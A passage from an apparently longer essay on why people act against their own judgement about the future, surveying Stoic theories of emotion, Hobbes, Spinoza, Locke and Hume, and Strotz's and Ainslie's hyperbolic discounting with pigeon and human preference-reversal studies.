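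### Seneca's three movements

Galen, a second-century AD physician who quotes Chrysippus at length, accused him of contradicting himself. Chrysippus said that emotions are judgements of reason, but he also seemed to agree with Zeno of Citium, the founder of Stoicism, that people with an emotion disobey their own reason. In *Seneca's Defence*, Sorabji finds an answer in *On Anger*, where the Roman Stoic Seneca divides an episode of anger into three movements. The first is involuntary and only prepares the way for emotion. In the second, the person judges that he should take revenge because someone has wronged him. By the third, he wants revenge "come what may", whether or not it is appropriate.

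We can apply Seneca's three stages to the medical student whose lecturer ridiculed her. Her face burns before she has thought anything, which is a first movement. Next she judges that he has shamed her and that she ought to resign. A friend could still talk her out of it by showing that resigning is not the right response. At the third stage she means to resign whatever the consequences. She may have considered the two years she would lose while she was deciding, but she no longer asks whether resigning is a good idea, so the friend's argument can't change her mind. Seneca's account therefore allows someone with a single, undivided mind to stop considering later consequences in the course of an emotion.

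The Stoics could also use first movements to answer evidence for an irrational part of the soul. Posidonius, a Stoic of the early first century BC who admired Plato, collected cases of emotion without judgement. Animals and small children get angry although they cannot reason, and people sometimes weep without wanting to. He also reported that the musician Damon found young men behaving wildly while a woman played a pipe in the Phrygian mode. Damon told her to change to the Dorian mode, and the men calmed down at once, though the music had taught them nothing. Seneca could reply that these are all first movements and not yet emotions. He noted that animals may bellow in a frenzy and then go quietly back to feeding.

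Sorabji, in *Posidonius: Judgements Not Necessary for Emotion*, is not persuaded. Many people are really afraid of flying although they judge it safe. Calling their fear a mere first movement would save the theory by narrowing what counts as an emotion. Anyone who gives this reply also concedes a good deal to Plato, by accepting that people respond to appearances before judging them. But Seneca denies that this response can make anyone act. In his view, the student cannot resign just because her face is burning. She must first agree that she has been wronged and that resigning is called for.

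### Why grief fades

Ten years after her husband's death, a widow may still believe that losing him was a terrible thing, yet grieve much less than she did in the first week. This is a problem for anyone who says that grief is a judgement, since the judgement seems to have stayed while the grief has faded. The early Stoics noticed the problem themselves.

Zeno's solution, on some accounts, was to define distress as a "fresh" opinion that something bad is present. Later Stoics did not think freshness depended only on how much time had passed. Artemisia, for example, who built the Mausoleum in memory of her husband, kept her opinion fresh. The Stoics normally included "fresh" in their definitions of distress and pleasure but not in those of fear and appetite. Sorabji, in *Posidonius: Judgements Insufficient for Emotion*, suggests that this is because a fear of something on a particular date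 is unlikely to fade as the date approaches.

Chrysippus gave two explanations of why grief fades, in a passage that Galen quotes. He thought that a person goes on believing that something bad is present, but that as the belief grows older, the inner contraction weakens, and so does the impulse towards it. The first explanation leaves much unexplained, since we would still need to know why the contraction weakens. The second is more promising. Sorabji takes Chrysippus to mean that the second judgement fades, so that the widow still thinks her loss is bad but no longer thinks it appropriate to grieve. On this reading, one of the judgements that made up her grief has gone, so Chrysippus can still say that emotions are judgements.

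Brown connects this explanation with freshness. According to an ancient summary of Stoic ethics, the Stoics used "fresh" to mean apt to stir up a contraction or expansion. On this reading, someone with a fresh belief that something is bad also judges that some reaction is appropriate, but an older belief may no longer involve that judgement. Brown adds that Chrysippus was explaining why distress lessens, not how it could disappear while the belief remained.

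Posidonius objected that the word "fresh" explains nothing. It may help a definition pick out the right cases, but it doesn't explain why freshness should matter. The objection still has force on Brown's reading, in which a fresh belief is one that stirs up a reaction. Saying that the widow reacts less because her belief is no longer fresh would then only repeat that she reacts less. Chrysippus would need to explain why she no longer thinks grief is appropriate. Sometimes he could, for example if she now sees that mourning is pointless.

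Posidonius was more interested in people whose emotions fade through exhaustion. Suppose a man has spent a week hunting for an enemy and is too worn out to feel angry any more. He still thinks that his enemy wronged him and that revenge would be right, which are the two judgements Chrysippus required for anger.

To explain such cases, Posidonius returned to Plato's image of reason as a charioteer with two horses, one eager for victory and the other for bodily pleasures. Sorabji notes in *Posidonius on the Irrational Forces in Emotion* that Posidonius usually called these irrational forces capacities rather than parts of the soul. He thought they had movements of their own, and that an emotion subsides when they have had enough or are tired out. He compared this to a horse that bolts with its rider until it tires or gets what it wanted, and then lets him take control again. He added that trainers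 let young animals exhaust themselves before trying to control them. He also used Chrysippus's own words against him, quoting his statement that people get their fill of an emotion and that reason then finds its way back in.

Nearly all of this comes from Galen, who wanted to support Plato against Chrysippus. Some scholars doubt that a loyal Stoic would have accepted irrational forces in the soul. Sorabji thinks Galen is a partisan but careful reporter, and points out that Posidonius could have seen himself as returning to what Zeno and his successor Cleanthes taught before Chrysippus changed it.

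Even if Galen reports him accurately, Posidonius has not shown that we need the horses. Sorabji suggests that exhaustion may calm an emotion by weakening attention. The exhausted man still believes that his enemy wronged him, but is too tired to dwell on it. Similarly, someone escaping from a fire may judge that she is in danger and must flee, yet feel no fear until she is safe and starts to think about what might have happened. Her attention has shifted without any change in her judgement. If attention can explain the cases of exhaustion, they show that judging is not enough for emotion, but not that anything in us is irrational in Plato's sense.

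Cicero, writing not long after Posidonius, did explain why freshness matters. He says recent evils seem larger than they are. As time passes, people reflect on what has happened or get used to it, and they learn that it was smaller than it seemed, or too small to ruin a happy life, or no evil at all. This is close to what Socrates says about pleasures in the *Protagoras*, except that Cicero applies it to evils that have already arrived. It also fits Posidonius's advice to dwell on misfortunes in advance, so that they are already familiar when they come. But Cicero supposes that the mourner's belief has changed, so he doesn't address the original problem of the widow who grieves less while thinking her loss as great as ever. Sorabji also observes that only the last of Cicero's lessons, that there was no evil at all, should remove distress completely.

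### Evils that nobody pictures

Posidonius's second argument that judgement is not enough to produce emotion has more to do with looking ahead. He said that when reasoning persuades people that something bad is present or approaching, they are not frightened or distressed until they form an image of it. Sorabji illustrates this with Hitler's invasion of Czechoslovakia. Some people in Britain may have judged that the invasion was bad for both countries and that Britain ought to respond, yet felt neither pity nor fear because they could not imagine it. Posidonius used the same point to explain why Stoics who are trying to become virtuous feel no distress at falling short, although they think that nothing is worse. They reached this belief by reasoning and have no image of what it describes.

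If Posidonius is right, people could have short-sighted feelings without making any mistake. The medical student may know exactly how much the anatomy exam matters and feel nothing about it, because she pictures the party and not the exam. Obdrzalek also thinks that we picture near pleasures in more detail, but she holds that the detail leads us to overestimate them, which Posidonius's explanation doesn't require.

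On his account, distance in time matters only because it makes things harder to imagine. A thirty-year-old who vividly imagines being poor at eighty may be frightened, while someone with no picture of next week's operation may feel calm about it. This counts against the idea that a part of the mind cannot respond to the distant future.

Posidonius linked images to the divided soul. He thought reason could stir the irrational part only by presenting it with something like a visible picture. Sorabji suspects that Posidonius relied on the false principle that a cause must resemble its effect, but thinks he was right about images. If so, we can accept Posidonius's view of images without accepting a divided soul. A follower of Chrysippus might say that people seldom judge a reaction appropriate until they have a vivid image of what they would be reacting to.

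### Don't anger and fear look ahead?

Anger is a difficulty for the view that emotions ignore the future. The Stoics classed it as an appetite for revenge, which has yet to happen, and some angry people wait and plot for years to get it. Aristotle defines anger in the *Rhetoric* (II.2) as a desire for revenge, accompanied by pain, in response to an apparent slight, and he compares angry people's images of their revenge to those of dreams.

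Plato and Aristotle can answer that anger supplies the goal and reason works out how to reach it. Medea plans her revenge carefully. Her anger gives her the goal of making Jason suffer, and that goal leaves out her own life afterwards, without her children. She can see what she will lose by her revenge, and she says so. Seneca's "come what may" describes a similar state, in which someone thinks hard about how to get revenge but no longer about whether to take it.

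Fear is surprisingly short-sighted for an emotion about the future. In the *Rhetoric* (II.5), Aristotle traces it to a mental picture of a coming evil and says that people fear such evils only when they seem close. We all know that we will die, he notes, but we are not troubled while death is far off.

When an evil appears close, fear can improve a person's planning. Aristotle observes that it "sets us thinking what can be done", provided we have some hope of escape. Posidonius made a similar point against Chrysippus, who he thought believed that people always turn away from reason when they feel an emotion. Agamemnon, the Greek commander at Troy, for example, was afraid that the Trojans would defeat his army and went to the wise old Nestor for advice.

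Aristotle also thought that a speaker could change how close a danger appears. To frighten listeners, the speaker should point out that the same thing has happened to people stronger than they are, or is happening now to others like themselves. The danger is no nearer than before, but the listeners can more easily imagine it happening to them. Emotions can also make the future look better than it is. In a passage Moss quotes from the *Rhetoric* (II.1), Aristotle says that when people are hopeful and desire something pleasant, it appears to them that it will happen and be good.

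His example of death is hard for both sides to explain. People who are untroubled by a distant death know that it is coming, and most of them think it is a great evil. Chrysippus would have to say that they don't yet judge it appropriate to avoid death, although many of them already take care to stay alive. Plato could say that the lower part of the soul ignores death while it is far off. But the terror people feel when death is close comes from that same part, so he would still have to explain why nearness makes the difference.

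## Why does the present move us more than the future, even when we judge correctly?

Aristotle noticed that death seldom troubles people until it is close, but he did little to explain why. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, several philosophers explained such cases by treating motives as forces. On this view, a correct judgement may still lose to a passion, because its truth adds nothing to its strength, and present things usually move us more than future ones. Thomas Hobbes partly anticipated this view, Baruch Spinoza developed it into a system, and John Locke and David Hume offered rival accounts of what makes a motive strong.

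### Magnifying glasses and telescopes

In *De Homine* (1658), Hobbes says that passions obstruct right reasoning because they favour the apparent and most immediate good (XII.1). He explains what makes a good merely apparent in XI.5, which Brum Torres quotes at length in *Notas sobre a concepção hobbesiana das relações do desejo e da razão*. Good and bad things often come joined in a chain that nobody can break, and the chain is worth having if it contains more good than bad. Inexperienced people accept a chain for the good they can see and suffer the bad later. Chadwick (2024), in *The Compatibility of Individual and Common Good in Hobbes's Philosophy*, gives the example of drinking too much wine. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes had another way to detect an apparent good. If only the person pursuing a thing can see its attraction, the attraction may be an illusion.

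Hobbes's best-known image for this failing comes from a discussion of taxes in *Leviathan* (1651), at the end of the chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*. Subjects resent paying for their defence in peacetime. Hobbes says everyone has "notable multiplying glasses", their passions and self-love, which make every little payment look like a great grievance. But people lack the "prospective glasses", or telescopes, of moral and civil science, which would show them the distant miseries they are paying to avoid.

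Plato's art of measurement is for comparing two pleasures that a person already has in view. Hobbes's taxpayer has a different problem, because he sees the payment enlarged and is blind, in the sense used earlier, to the later civil war. A telescope would help him by bringing the war into view.

Jean Hampton, whom Brum Torres cites, observed that Hobbes's passage about chains describes a mistake in reasoning, not a passion disturbing anyone's thoughts. If that were Hobbes's whole view, a person who calculated correctly would choose correctly.

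In *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes an appetite as a small motion inside the body towards whatever causes it. Deliberation is a series of appetites and aversions, and the will is the last of these before the person acts. Hobbes rejected the traditional definition of the will as rational appetite because it would mean that no one could voluntarily act against reason, which people plainly do. He says a monarch whose private interest conflicts with the public interest will usually choose the private one, because people's passions are "commonly more potent than their Reason". In *De Cive* (III.32), he says we cannot get rid of the irrational appetite that makes us prefer a present good to a future one.

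Hobbes thinks every motive is a desire or an aversion, so, as Chadwick points out, he cannot strictly mean a contest between reason and passion. He needs instead to distinguish rational desires, which aim at things likely to preserve us, from irrational ones. A correct calculation can then change what someone does only by producing a desire or an aversion that lasts until they act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes on the Emotions* finds in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* the view that only other passions, above all fear, can restrain people's passions.

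The entry also raises the puzzle of what would move anyone to use fear to support reason. Brum Torres answers that the people Hobbes describes already care about the future. They want to secure the way to whatever they will desire later, as well as enjoy what they desire now, and both depend on staying alive. Fear of death can therefore cancel their preference for the present.

Anxiety about the future can move only people who feel it. Hobbes compares the person who looks too far ahead to Prometheus, chained to a mountain with a wide view while an eagle eats his liver. Such a person fears death, poverty or some other calamity all day and finds relief only in sleep. Most people are less anxious than this, so Hobbes relied on a sovereign to frighten them with more immediate punishments.

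### Spinoza's argument that a true judgement can lose

The fourth part of Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677), on human bondage, explains why people see what is better but do what is worse. Its subject is the "affect", a change in the body's power of acting together with the idea of that change. Joy is an increase in power and sadness a decrease. An affect is a passion when something outside the person is part of its cause.

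Like Aristotle, Spinoza uses the sun as an example. We imagine it to be about two hundred feet away, and it still looks that close after we learn its true distance. In proposition 14 he applies the same thought to feelings, arguing that knowledge of good and evil can restrain an affect only because it is itself an affect, not because it is true. For Spinoza, knowing that something is good means being conscious of a joy. The medical student's judgement that she ought to revise therefore has some force of its own, but being correct does not add to that force.

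Several propositions explain why that force is often too small:

- An affect is stronger when we imagine its cause as present (proposition 9). An image of a future thing is the same in kind as an image of a present one, but it grows weaker when we are aware of other things that rule out its being here now.
- We respond more strongly to something in the near future than to something further off (proposition 10), because less stands between it and the present.
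- Beyond the longest interval that we can distinctly imagine, everything affects us equally faintly, even if the things themselves are far apart in time (the corollary to proposition 10).
- Many other desires can extinguish a desire that comes from true knowledge (proposition 15). Such a desire has only the person's own power behind it, while a passion also draws on outside causes, which can exceed that power without limit.
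- Pleasures of the moment can extinguish it more easily when the knowledge concerns the future (proposition 16), and more easily still when the future thing may not happen (proposition 17).

All of this makes it harder for the student to revise on Thursday evening, because the exam is weeks away, she may fail it even if she revises, and she can hear the music from her room. The corollary also implies, though Spinoza doesn't say so, that when two goods are both too distant to imagine distinctly, their timing weakens a person's desire for each equally. She may well prefer the larger good then, but her preference could change when the smaller one comes close enough to imagine distinctly.

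Spinoza ends this part of the argument by quoting Ovid's line about seeing and approving the better course but following the worse, and Ecclesiastes on knowledge bringing sorrow. He denies that ignorance is therefore better than knowledge, and says we need to learn what reason cannot do before we can find out what it can.

According to Spinoza's proposition 62, when we conceive things by reason, we conceive them as necessary and without relation to time, so a future good affects us as much as a present one. Proposition 66 adds that someone guided by reason would want a greater future good more than a lesser present one. But this would require adequate knowledge of how long things last and when they will exist, which we don't have. We place things in time by imagination, through which present things affect us more. The student can know in general that learning anatomy is good for her, but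 to apply this knowledge to an exam on a particular date, she has to rely on imagination, which makes the exam seem faint.

This explanation doesn't depend on a lower part of the soul. In *Spinoza's Account of Akrasia*, Lin (2006) emphasises that Spinoza treats every idea as both a belief and a desire. Plato and Aristotle identify reason with one part of a person and expect it to rule the rest, whereas Spinoza thinks all of a person's innate tendencies are rational. For him, a desire is irrational to the extent that it gets its strength from outside the person.

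### How could distance in time weaken an idea?

Spinoza's proof of proposition 9 is weak. It depends on an earlier proposition (II.17), that the mind regards a thing as present until something excludes its presence. Jonathan Bennett objected that II.17 is not about how intense an idea is, so no conclusion about intensity can follow from it. Lin agrees, but thinks Spinoza could have given a better argument from other parts of his system.

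Lin begins with Spinoza's view that ideas have causal power. Suppose a thirsty man has the idea of a glass of water on the table. Unless another idea opposes this one, he will reach for the glass, and in that sense he already believes that the water is there. If he also has the idea that the glass contains turpentine, the stronger idea determines what he does. The weaker idea still exerts force, but not enough to prevail. Lin argues that by "intensity" Spinoza means this power to produce effects rather than vividness. An idea of something absent is less intense because another idea counteracts it.

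Lin applies this to time by adapting an example of Spinoza's. In Lin's version, a man sees Peter in the morning, Simon at noon and James in the evening. When he sees Peter the next morning, he thinks of Simon and then of James. He locates James in the future through this chain of associations. Each link, together with those before it, forms an idea that conflicts with James's being present now. The idea of a more distant event has a longer chain and so meets more opposition. It uses more of its force overcoming that opposition and has less left to move him.

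Anticipation can still move people to act. Spinoza holds that imagining a future pleasure puts us in much the same state as enjoying it, so the thought of good health may please someone now and help her keep to a diet. The chain weakens the effect of that pleasure but doesn't change how it feels.

Lin's reconstruction is ingenious, but it assumes that later events have longer chains. The student might imagine next week lecture by lecture and then jump to the day she qualifies as a doctor. The chain to her qualification would have fewer links than the chain to next Friday's seminar, so on Lin's account her qualification should move her more. Spinoza could say that she has no distinct idea of an interval of several years, so the corollary to proposition 10 applies. But then something other than the length of the chain would explain why her qualification seems so faint.

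Lin raises a different doubt about Spinoza's claim that reason disregards time. Spinoza holds that the only rational aim is self-preservation, which people pursue by increasing their power. Lin compares a plan that gives someone one unit of power today and ten tomorrow with a plan that gives five on each day. The first plan gives more power in total, eleven units against ten. But suppose danger is equally likely to come on either day, and surviving it takes three units. The first plan then gives an even chance of survival, while the second makes survival certain. So a person who wants to survive must care how her power is spread over time.

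Lin considers the reply that through reason we see everything as necessary and so never face this sort of uncertainty. He rejects it because nobody can know the whole chain of causes. The demand to disregard time either doesn't apply to people as they are or may be bad advice for them. This is a serious problem for Spinoza's wording, but not for temporal neutrality as defined earlier. In Lin's example, the day matters only because of the danger it may bring, and a temporally neutral person can take that danger into account.

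Things other than nearness can also make a passion strong. Lin discusses Davidson's example of a man who is nearly asleep when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that he should stay in bed, because getting up may ruin his sleep before an important day, but he gets up anyway. He doesn't do it for immediate pleasure, since he was already comfortable. Years of training have given his habit more force than his judgement, so Proposition 15 explains the case without the propositions about time.

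### Locke on uneasiness

In the first edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke accepted the common opinion that the greater good in view determines the will. For the second edition (1694), he revised the chapter on power (II.xxi) to claim instead that the will follows some present uneasiness, usually the most pressing one. He uses "uneasiness" for any bodily pain or mental disquiet, including the discomfort of wanting something one doesn't have.

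Locke describes a drunkard who sees that he is ruining his health and wasting his estate. The man admits that what he is losing is far better than a glass of wine and idle talk, and between drinking sessions he resolves to stop. But when his usual hour comes, he misses his companions and his drink, and the discomfort drives him to the tavern, even though he has neither overlooked nor underrated the greater good. Locke quotes the same line of Ovid that Spinoza does.

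Locke explains the drunkard's behaviour by saying that only what is present can act on the mind. A man can have a present idea of his future health, but the health itself is not present. Unless the idea makes him uneasy for want of health, he merely contemplates it. Pain is different because anyone in pain already wants to be rid of it. We can lack a great good and still be content, so a small discomfort now may outweigh a large benefit later.

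Locke supports this with an argument about heaven. Many people think that eternal happiness is at least possible and that no earthly pleasure compares with it. If the greatest good in view determined the will, they would pursue heaven steadily and neglect almost everything else, but very few of them do. A critic could object that they doubt heaven exists, or discount it because it is far away. For Locke, though, even a small chance of an infinite good ought to outweigh any earthly pleasure if the will simply followed the greater good.

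Locke has two explanations for why people choose badly. Some, like the drunkard, judge the later pain correctly but give way to a present uneasiness. Others misjudge the pain because it is distant. He makes this second point later in the chapter, where he repeats Plato's comparison between near pleasures and near objects, and says that nobody would drink if the headache came with the first sip.

Locke thinks people can usually suspend a desire, putting off acting on it while they examine what would follow. He calls this power the source of all liberty. Examination can correct their mistakes and also change what they want. Someone who considers an absent good for long enough can come to want it in proportion to its value. She is then uneasy without it, and this uneasiness can compete with that of her original desire. Locke allows that the power to suspend a desire sometimes fails, as when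 a man is on the rack or overcome by violent love or anger.

Suspending a decision is hard to reconcile with the rest of Locke's theory. It is an action, so it should need an uneasiness of its own. The drunkard who most needs to stop and think may feel no such uneasiness at eight o'clock. Leibniz, who wrote a detailed reply to the *Essay*, argued that only a contrary inclination can hold a strong desire in check. He allowed that we can turn our minds to something else, but said we must prepare beforehand because it is difficult to remember to do this in the middle of a passion. On Lin's account, Spinoza leaves even less room for a special power to suspend, because a person suspends judgement when two opposed ideas are equally strong, without any act of will.

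### Hume on calm and violent passions

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume agrees with Spinoza that only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion (2.3.3). We learn by reasoning what is true and what will lead to what, but this knowledge cannot move us unless we already care about something it concerns. But people often say that reason defeats passion, and Hume has to explain what they have noticed.

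Hume answers that some passions are calm, such as benevolence, the love of life, kindness to children, and a general desire for good and aversion to evil. They cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. When someone saves money despite a craving to spend it, her desire for her own good has overcome the craving. Hume says we call it strength of mind when calm passions prevail over violent ones.

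The argument depends on distinguishing a passion's violence from its strength. A passion is violent if it agitates the person who has it, and strong if it greatly influences what she does. The student's wish to be a doctor is calm and strong, since she hardly feels it but it gets her to nine o'clock lectures all winter. An urge to hit the lecturer might be violent but weak, making her tremble with no chance that she would act on it. Hume adds that a passion often becomes calmer as it becomes a settled habit, without losing any influence.

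Hume uses the distinction between calm and violent passions against both of Locke's positions. People often act knowingly against their own interest, so the greatest good in view does not always determine the will. They also often resist a violent passion for the sake of their plans, so present uneasiness cannot be the only thing that determines it. Locke might save his theory by saying that the calm person is slightly uneasy too, but he would have to admit that a barely perceptible uneasiness can outweigh an acute one. How uneasy someone feels would then be a poor guide to what she will do.

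Hume argues that the same good can cause a violent passion when it is near but only a calm desire when it is remote (2.3.4). Violent passions generally influence us more, so a near good usually has an advantage even over a greater, remote one. Separately, he denies that preferring the lesser good is contrary to reason.

Hume attributes the present's stronger influence to the imagination (2.3.7). Our senses and feelings keep bringing our attention back to where and when we are. To think of something distant, we have to pass in thought through everything in between, and we have to start again each time our attention returns to the present. These interruptions weaken the idea. Hume says a man will ignore you if you talk about his condition thirty years from now, but will listen if you talk about tomorrow.

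Hume's account is close to the chain of associations that Lin finds in Spinoza. In both, something between the present and the future event reduces the event's influence on us. But Lin's Spinoza is concerned with an idea's power, not its vividness, while Hume thinks the idea has less influence because it is less lively. Hume's account therefore also predicts that a good we can imagine only in general terms should move us less, even if time has nothing to do with it.

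Hume gives an example (2.3.6). Themistocles told the Athenians that he had a plan that would greatly benefit the city but would fail if he made it public. They asked Aristides to hear it for them. He reported that nothing could be more advantageous or more unjust, and the people rejected the plan. Historians admired them for this. Hume was less impressed, because the Athenians knew only that the plan offered some advantage. The same advantage would have tempted them more if they had been able to picture it. Posidonius had said much the same about evils that people don't picture.

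We can sometimes resist the pull of what is near. Hume says that when calm passions are "corroborated by reflection, and seconded by resolution", they can control even the most furious violent ones (2.3.8). He thinks people differ greatly in how well they manage this, and that the same person differs from one time to another. He trusts resolution less for people in general, and looks to government to give some of them a present interest in the common good.

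### What would keep the student at her desk?

On Thursday at eight, the student still judges that she ought to revise. Hobbes would ask whether she has considered all the consequences of going to the party, including the lost evening, the failed exam and perhaps the repeated year. If she has and still wants to go, he would expect only a stronger passion to stop her, such as a fear of being thrown off the course. That fear might be more likely to stop her the night before the exam than several weeks earlier.

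Spinoza would also look for a stronger affect, though not necessarily fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza on the Emotions* explains that understanding something increases the mind's power, so reasoning brings joy even before anyone acts on its conclusions. If the student starts to see how the nerves of the hand fit together, she may enjoy the work enough to forget the music. That pleasure is present, so it lacks the disadvantages of a pleasure weeks away. But it won't help her if she finds anatomy dull or is too restless to open the book.

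Locke would have the student put off deciding whether to stop studying and think about failing until the thought troubled her. Hume would expect her wish to be a doctor, backed by long habit, to keep her studying, perhaps without much feeling. So they disagree about a student who works contentedly through the evening and scarcely thinks about failure. On Locke's theory, some uneasiness must be keeping her at work. Hume's description is more natural, since plenty of people work every day without being distressed by the thought of not doing it. But habit may not be enough when a friend knocks on the door, and then she may need the pause that Locke recommends.

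A sceptic could object that appealing to a desire's force explains nothing. Whether the student goes to the party or stays in, we can say that she acted on the stronger motive. We seem to learn how strong a motive was only by seeing what she did. Hume is especially open to this objection, because he says that a strong passion may hardly be felt.

Spinoza and Hume also make testable claims about what makes a motive stronger or weaker. They predict that the student will find it easier to turn down Thursday's party on Monday than on Thursday, although her opinion of the exam is the same on both days. A person who kept her resolutions just as easily at the last moment as in advance would be a counterexample. Spinoza says that the force of a future good falls with distance until it is too faint to vary, and Hume says that it falls faster with distance in time than with distance in space, but neither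 says how much weaker a pleasure becomes with each day of delay.

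## Why do plans made in advance collapse when temptation comes close?

Spinoza and Hume did not say how fast a good's influence falls with delay. That rate determines whether a person's ranking of two future goods can change as the goods get closer. The economist Robert Strotz worked this out in the 1950s, and George Ainslie later used the idea to explain broken resolutions. On their account, people can abandon a plan without learning anything new or misjudging what either good is worth.

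### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

To discount a later good is to multiply its value by a factor that shrinks with delay. In exponential discounting, each day of delay removes the same fraction of whatever value is left:

present value = value × δ^delay

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its remaining value with each day of delay. In hyperbolic discounting, we divide by the delay instead:

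present value = value / (1 + k × delay)

A larger k means steeper discounting. We used almost the same rule earlier for the dinner and the concert, when we divided each pleasure by the number of days until it came. Adding 1 keeps the value of an immediate reward finite.

Suppose someone can choose between 50 units of a good on day 10 and 100 units on day 15, and can change her mind until day 10. The table shows what each reward is worth to her on different days under hyperbolic discounting (k = 1 per day) and exponential discounting (δ = 0.9).

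| Day | 50 units, hyperbolic | 100 units, hyperbolic | 50 units, exponential | 100 units, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 17.4 | 20.6 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 32.8 | 38.7 |
| 9 | 25 | 14.3 | 45 | 53.1 |
| 10 | 50 | 16.7 | 50 | 59.0 |

If she discounts hyperbolically, she plans on day 0 to wait for the larger reward. Her preference switches on day 6, four days before the smaller reward is due, and by day 9 she much prefers the smaller one. If she discounts exponentially, she prefers the larger reward on every date.

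The larger reward is twice as big as the smaller one and always comes five days later, so she will wait for it as long as the extra delay cuts its value by less than half. With exponential discounting, the delay always leaves 59% of the value (0.9^5), whether the five days begin tomorrow or next year. With hyperbolic discounting, it leaves 69% (11/16) when the smaller reward is ten days away, but only 29% (2/7) when the smaller reward is one day away.

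Steep discounting and inconsistent discounting are therefore different faults. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.8 prefers the smaller reward on every date, so she never gets the 100 units but also never breaks a plan. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 is much more patient. On day 0 she values the larger reward at 21, about the same as the exponential discounter in the table does. But her curves cross on day 9, and on day 10 she takes the 50 units. If k were below 0.2, she would wait for the larger reward, so hyperbolic discounting doesn't always lead to a reversal.

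### Strotz's proof

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person deciding how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over the years ahead. He left out risk to keep the problem simple, and asked whether the person would stick to the plan after a chance to reconsider it later, if everything had turned out as expected.

A plan may collapse if the weight a person gives a date depends on how far away it is, because that distance changes every day. Strotz, for example, might care more about drinking champagne on 26 September as the date gets closer, which may upset a plan he made earlier. If he looks forward to it only because 26 September is his birthday, his preference is the same in March as in August, so it cannot upset the plan.

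A person will keep to his plan only if the passing of time doesn't change the weight he gives to any future date relative to another. In Strotz's example, someone decides in 1956 how to divide his consumption between 1957 and 1958. When 1957 comes, the two years are zero and one year away instead of one and two. He will keep to his decision if the weight falls by the same proportion between zero and one year away as between one and two. For this to be true of every pair of dates, each year of delay must reduce the weight by the same proportion, and only exponential discounting does that.

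Strotz saw no reason why people should naturally discount in this special way. He supposed that most of us are born with a discount curve that falls steeply at first and then levels off, and that parents and social pressure teach us to plan more consistently. He called a person who fails to learn this and doesn't foresee his own changes of mind a spendthrift. A colleague pointed out to him that a spendthrift may still save more than a consistent planner who discounts more steeply. Strotz also considered someone who gives more weight to later satisfactions than to present ones, a kind of miser who would save for a purchase but keep postponing it.

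Strotz supported his guess about the shape of the curve with everyday examples. People who resolve to save more usually plan to start next month. The US Army attracted volunteers by offering them leave that began on the day they enlisted, and used-car sellers asked for no payment for two months. These examples fit a curve that falls steeply at first, but they don't rule out other explanations, such as a car buyer who may have no money until next month.

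In *Specious Reward* (1975), Ainslie credited Strotz with the only detailed modern analysis of the problem. Earlier economists had mostly blamed improvidence, a defect of will or an inability to picture distant goals. Ainslie argued that people and other animals discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, and that this is why they temporarily prefer rewards close at hand.

### Why no false belief is needed

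Socrates would say that on day 9 the person in our example must think the 50 units are the larger reward. On Strotz's and Ainslie's account, she can know that 100 is twice 50 and still prefer the 50. An art of measurement wouldn't help her, because she hasn't got the sizes wrong. The medical student at the party can likewise still think she ought to be revising, and feel torn.

In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Ainslie argues that a satisfactory theory of self-control must explain how people resist a temptation while paying full attention to it. A theory in which they could resist only by looking away or correcting a false impression would miss many ordinary cases.

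However, a discount curve shows only which reward someone prefers at each delay, not why. A person who overestimated near pleasures, as Socrates describes, could produce the same curve. People do sometimes expect to be happier with money now than with the same sum later, as the study by Kassam and colleagues found. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to ask people how much they expect to enjoy each reward as well as which one they want. If someone correctly predicted that she would enjoy the later reward more and still took the sooner one, Socrates would be wrong about her.

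### Reversals in pigeons

Researchers can give pigeons the same choice thousands of times with real rewards. In *Commitment, choice and self-control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) found that pigeons offered two seconds of access to grain immediately or four seconds of access after a four-second delay always took the smaller reward. But when the birds had to choose long enough beforehand, they picked the option that led only to the larger reward.

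Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, measured how this preference changed with delay in six hungry pigeons. Pecking a green key gave a bird two seconds of food after some delay, and pecking a white key gave it four seconds of food after a delay four seconds longer. The researchers varied the delay to the smaller reward from 0.01 to 12 seconds, over 320 sessions in 11 months.

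All six birds preferred the smaller reward when it came almost immediately, but switched to the larger one before the delay to the smaller reward reached eight seconds. When the researchers made the smaller reward almost immediate again, four of the birds went back to it, while the other two kept choosing the larger one. Perhaps those two had formed a habit during the months of longer delays. The experiment shows that a reversal doesn't require language or an explicit plan. However, the researchers tested the different delays in separate blocks of trials, so they didn't watch a bird choose the larger reward and then change its mind while waiting.

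### Reversals in people

The first results with people looked just as clear. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, offered 36 people pairs of delayed rewards. As the delays to both rewards were shortened, 34 of the 36 people switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one. Ainslie notes that people show this pattern for relief from a loud noise and for money delayed by weeks or longer, but not for small amounts of money received during a single session.

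Later studies have been less consistent. *In search of the preference reversal zone* (Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill, 2022) describes work by Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher in which people chose between two rewards, with and without an extra sixty days added to both delays. When each person's own hyperbolic curve predicted a reversal, most people didn't change their preference, and those who did were as likely to switch in the wrong direction as in the predicted one.

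Glautier and her or his co-authors' own experiment offers a stricter test, because it fitted the questions to each person.

Glautier and colleagues first asked 107 people hypothetical questions about £820 and £1,000 at various delays. They used the answers to estimate how steeply each person discounted each sum. They then calculated the delays at which that person's preference should reverse, and asked about those delays.

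Very few people reversed. Most chose the smaller sum whether it was immediate or delayed, so they were more impatient than their earlier answers implied. The test may have missed reversals at shorter delays. The first set of questions used delays averaging about four months, while the second averaged more than four years, and the curves may not hold over delays that long. Even so, the result counts against using a person's estimated k to predict when her resolve will fail.

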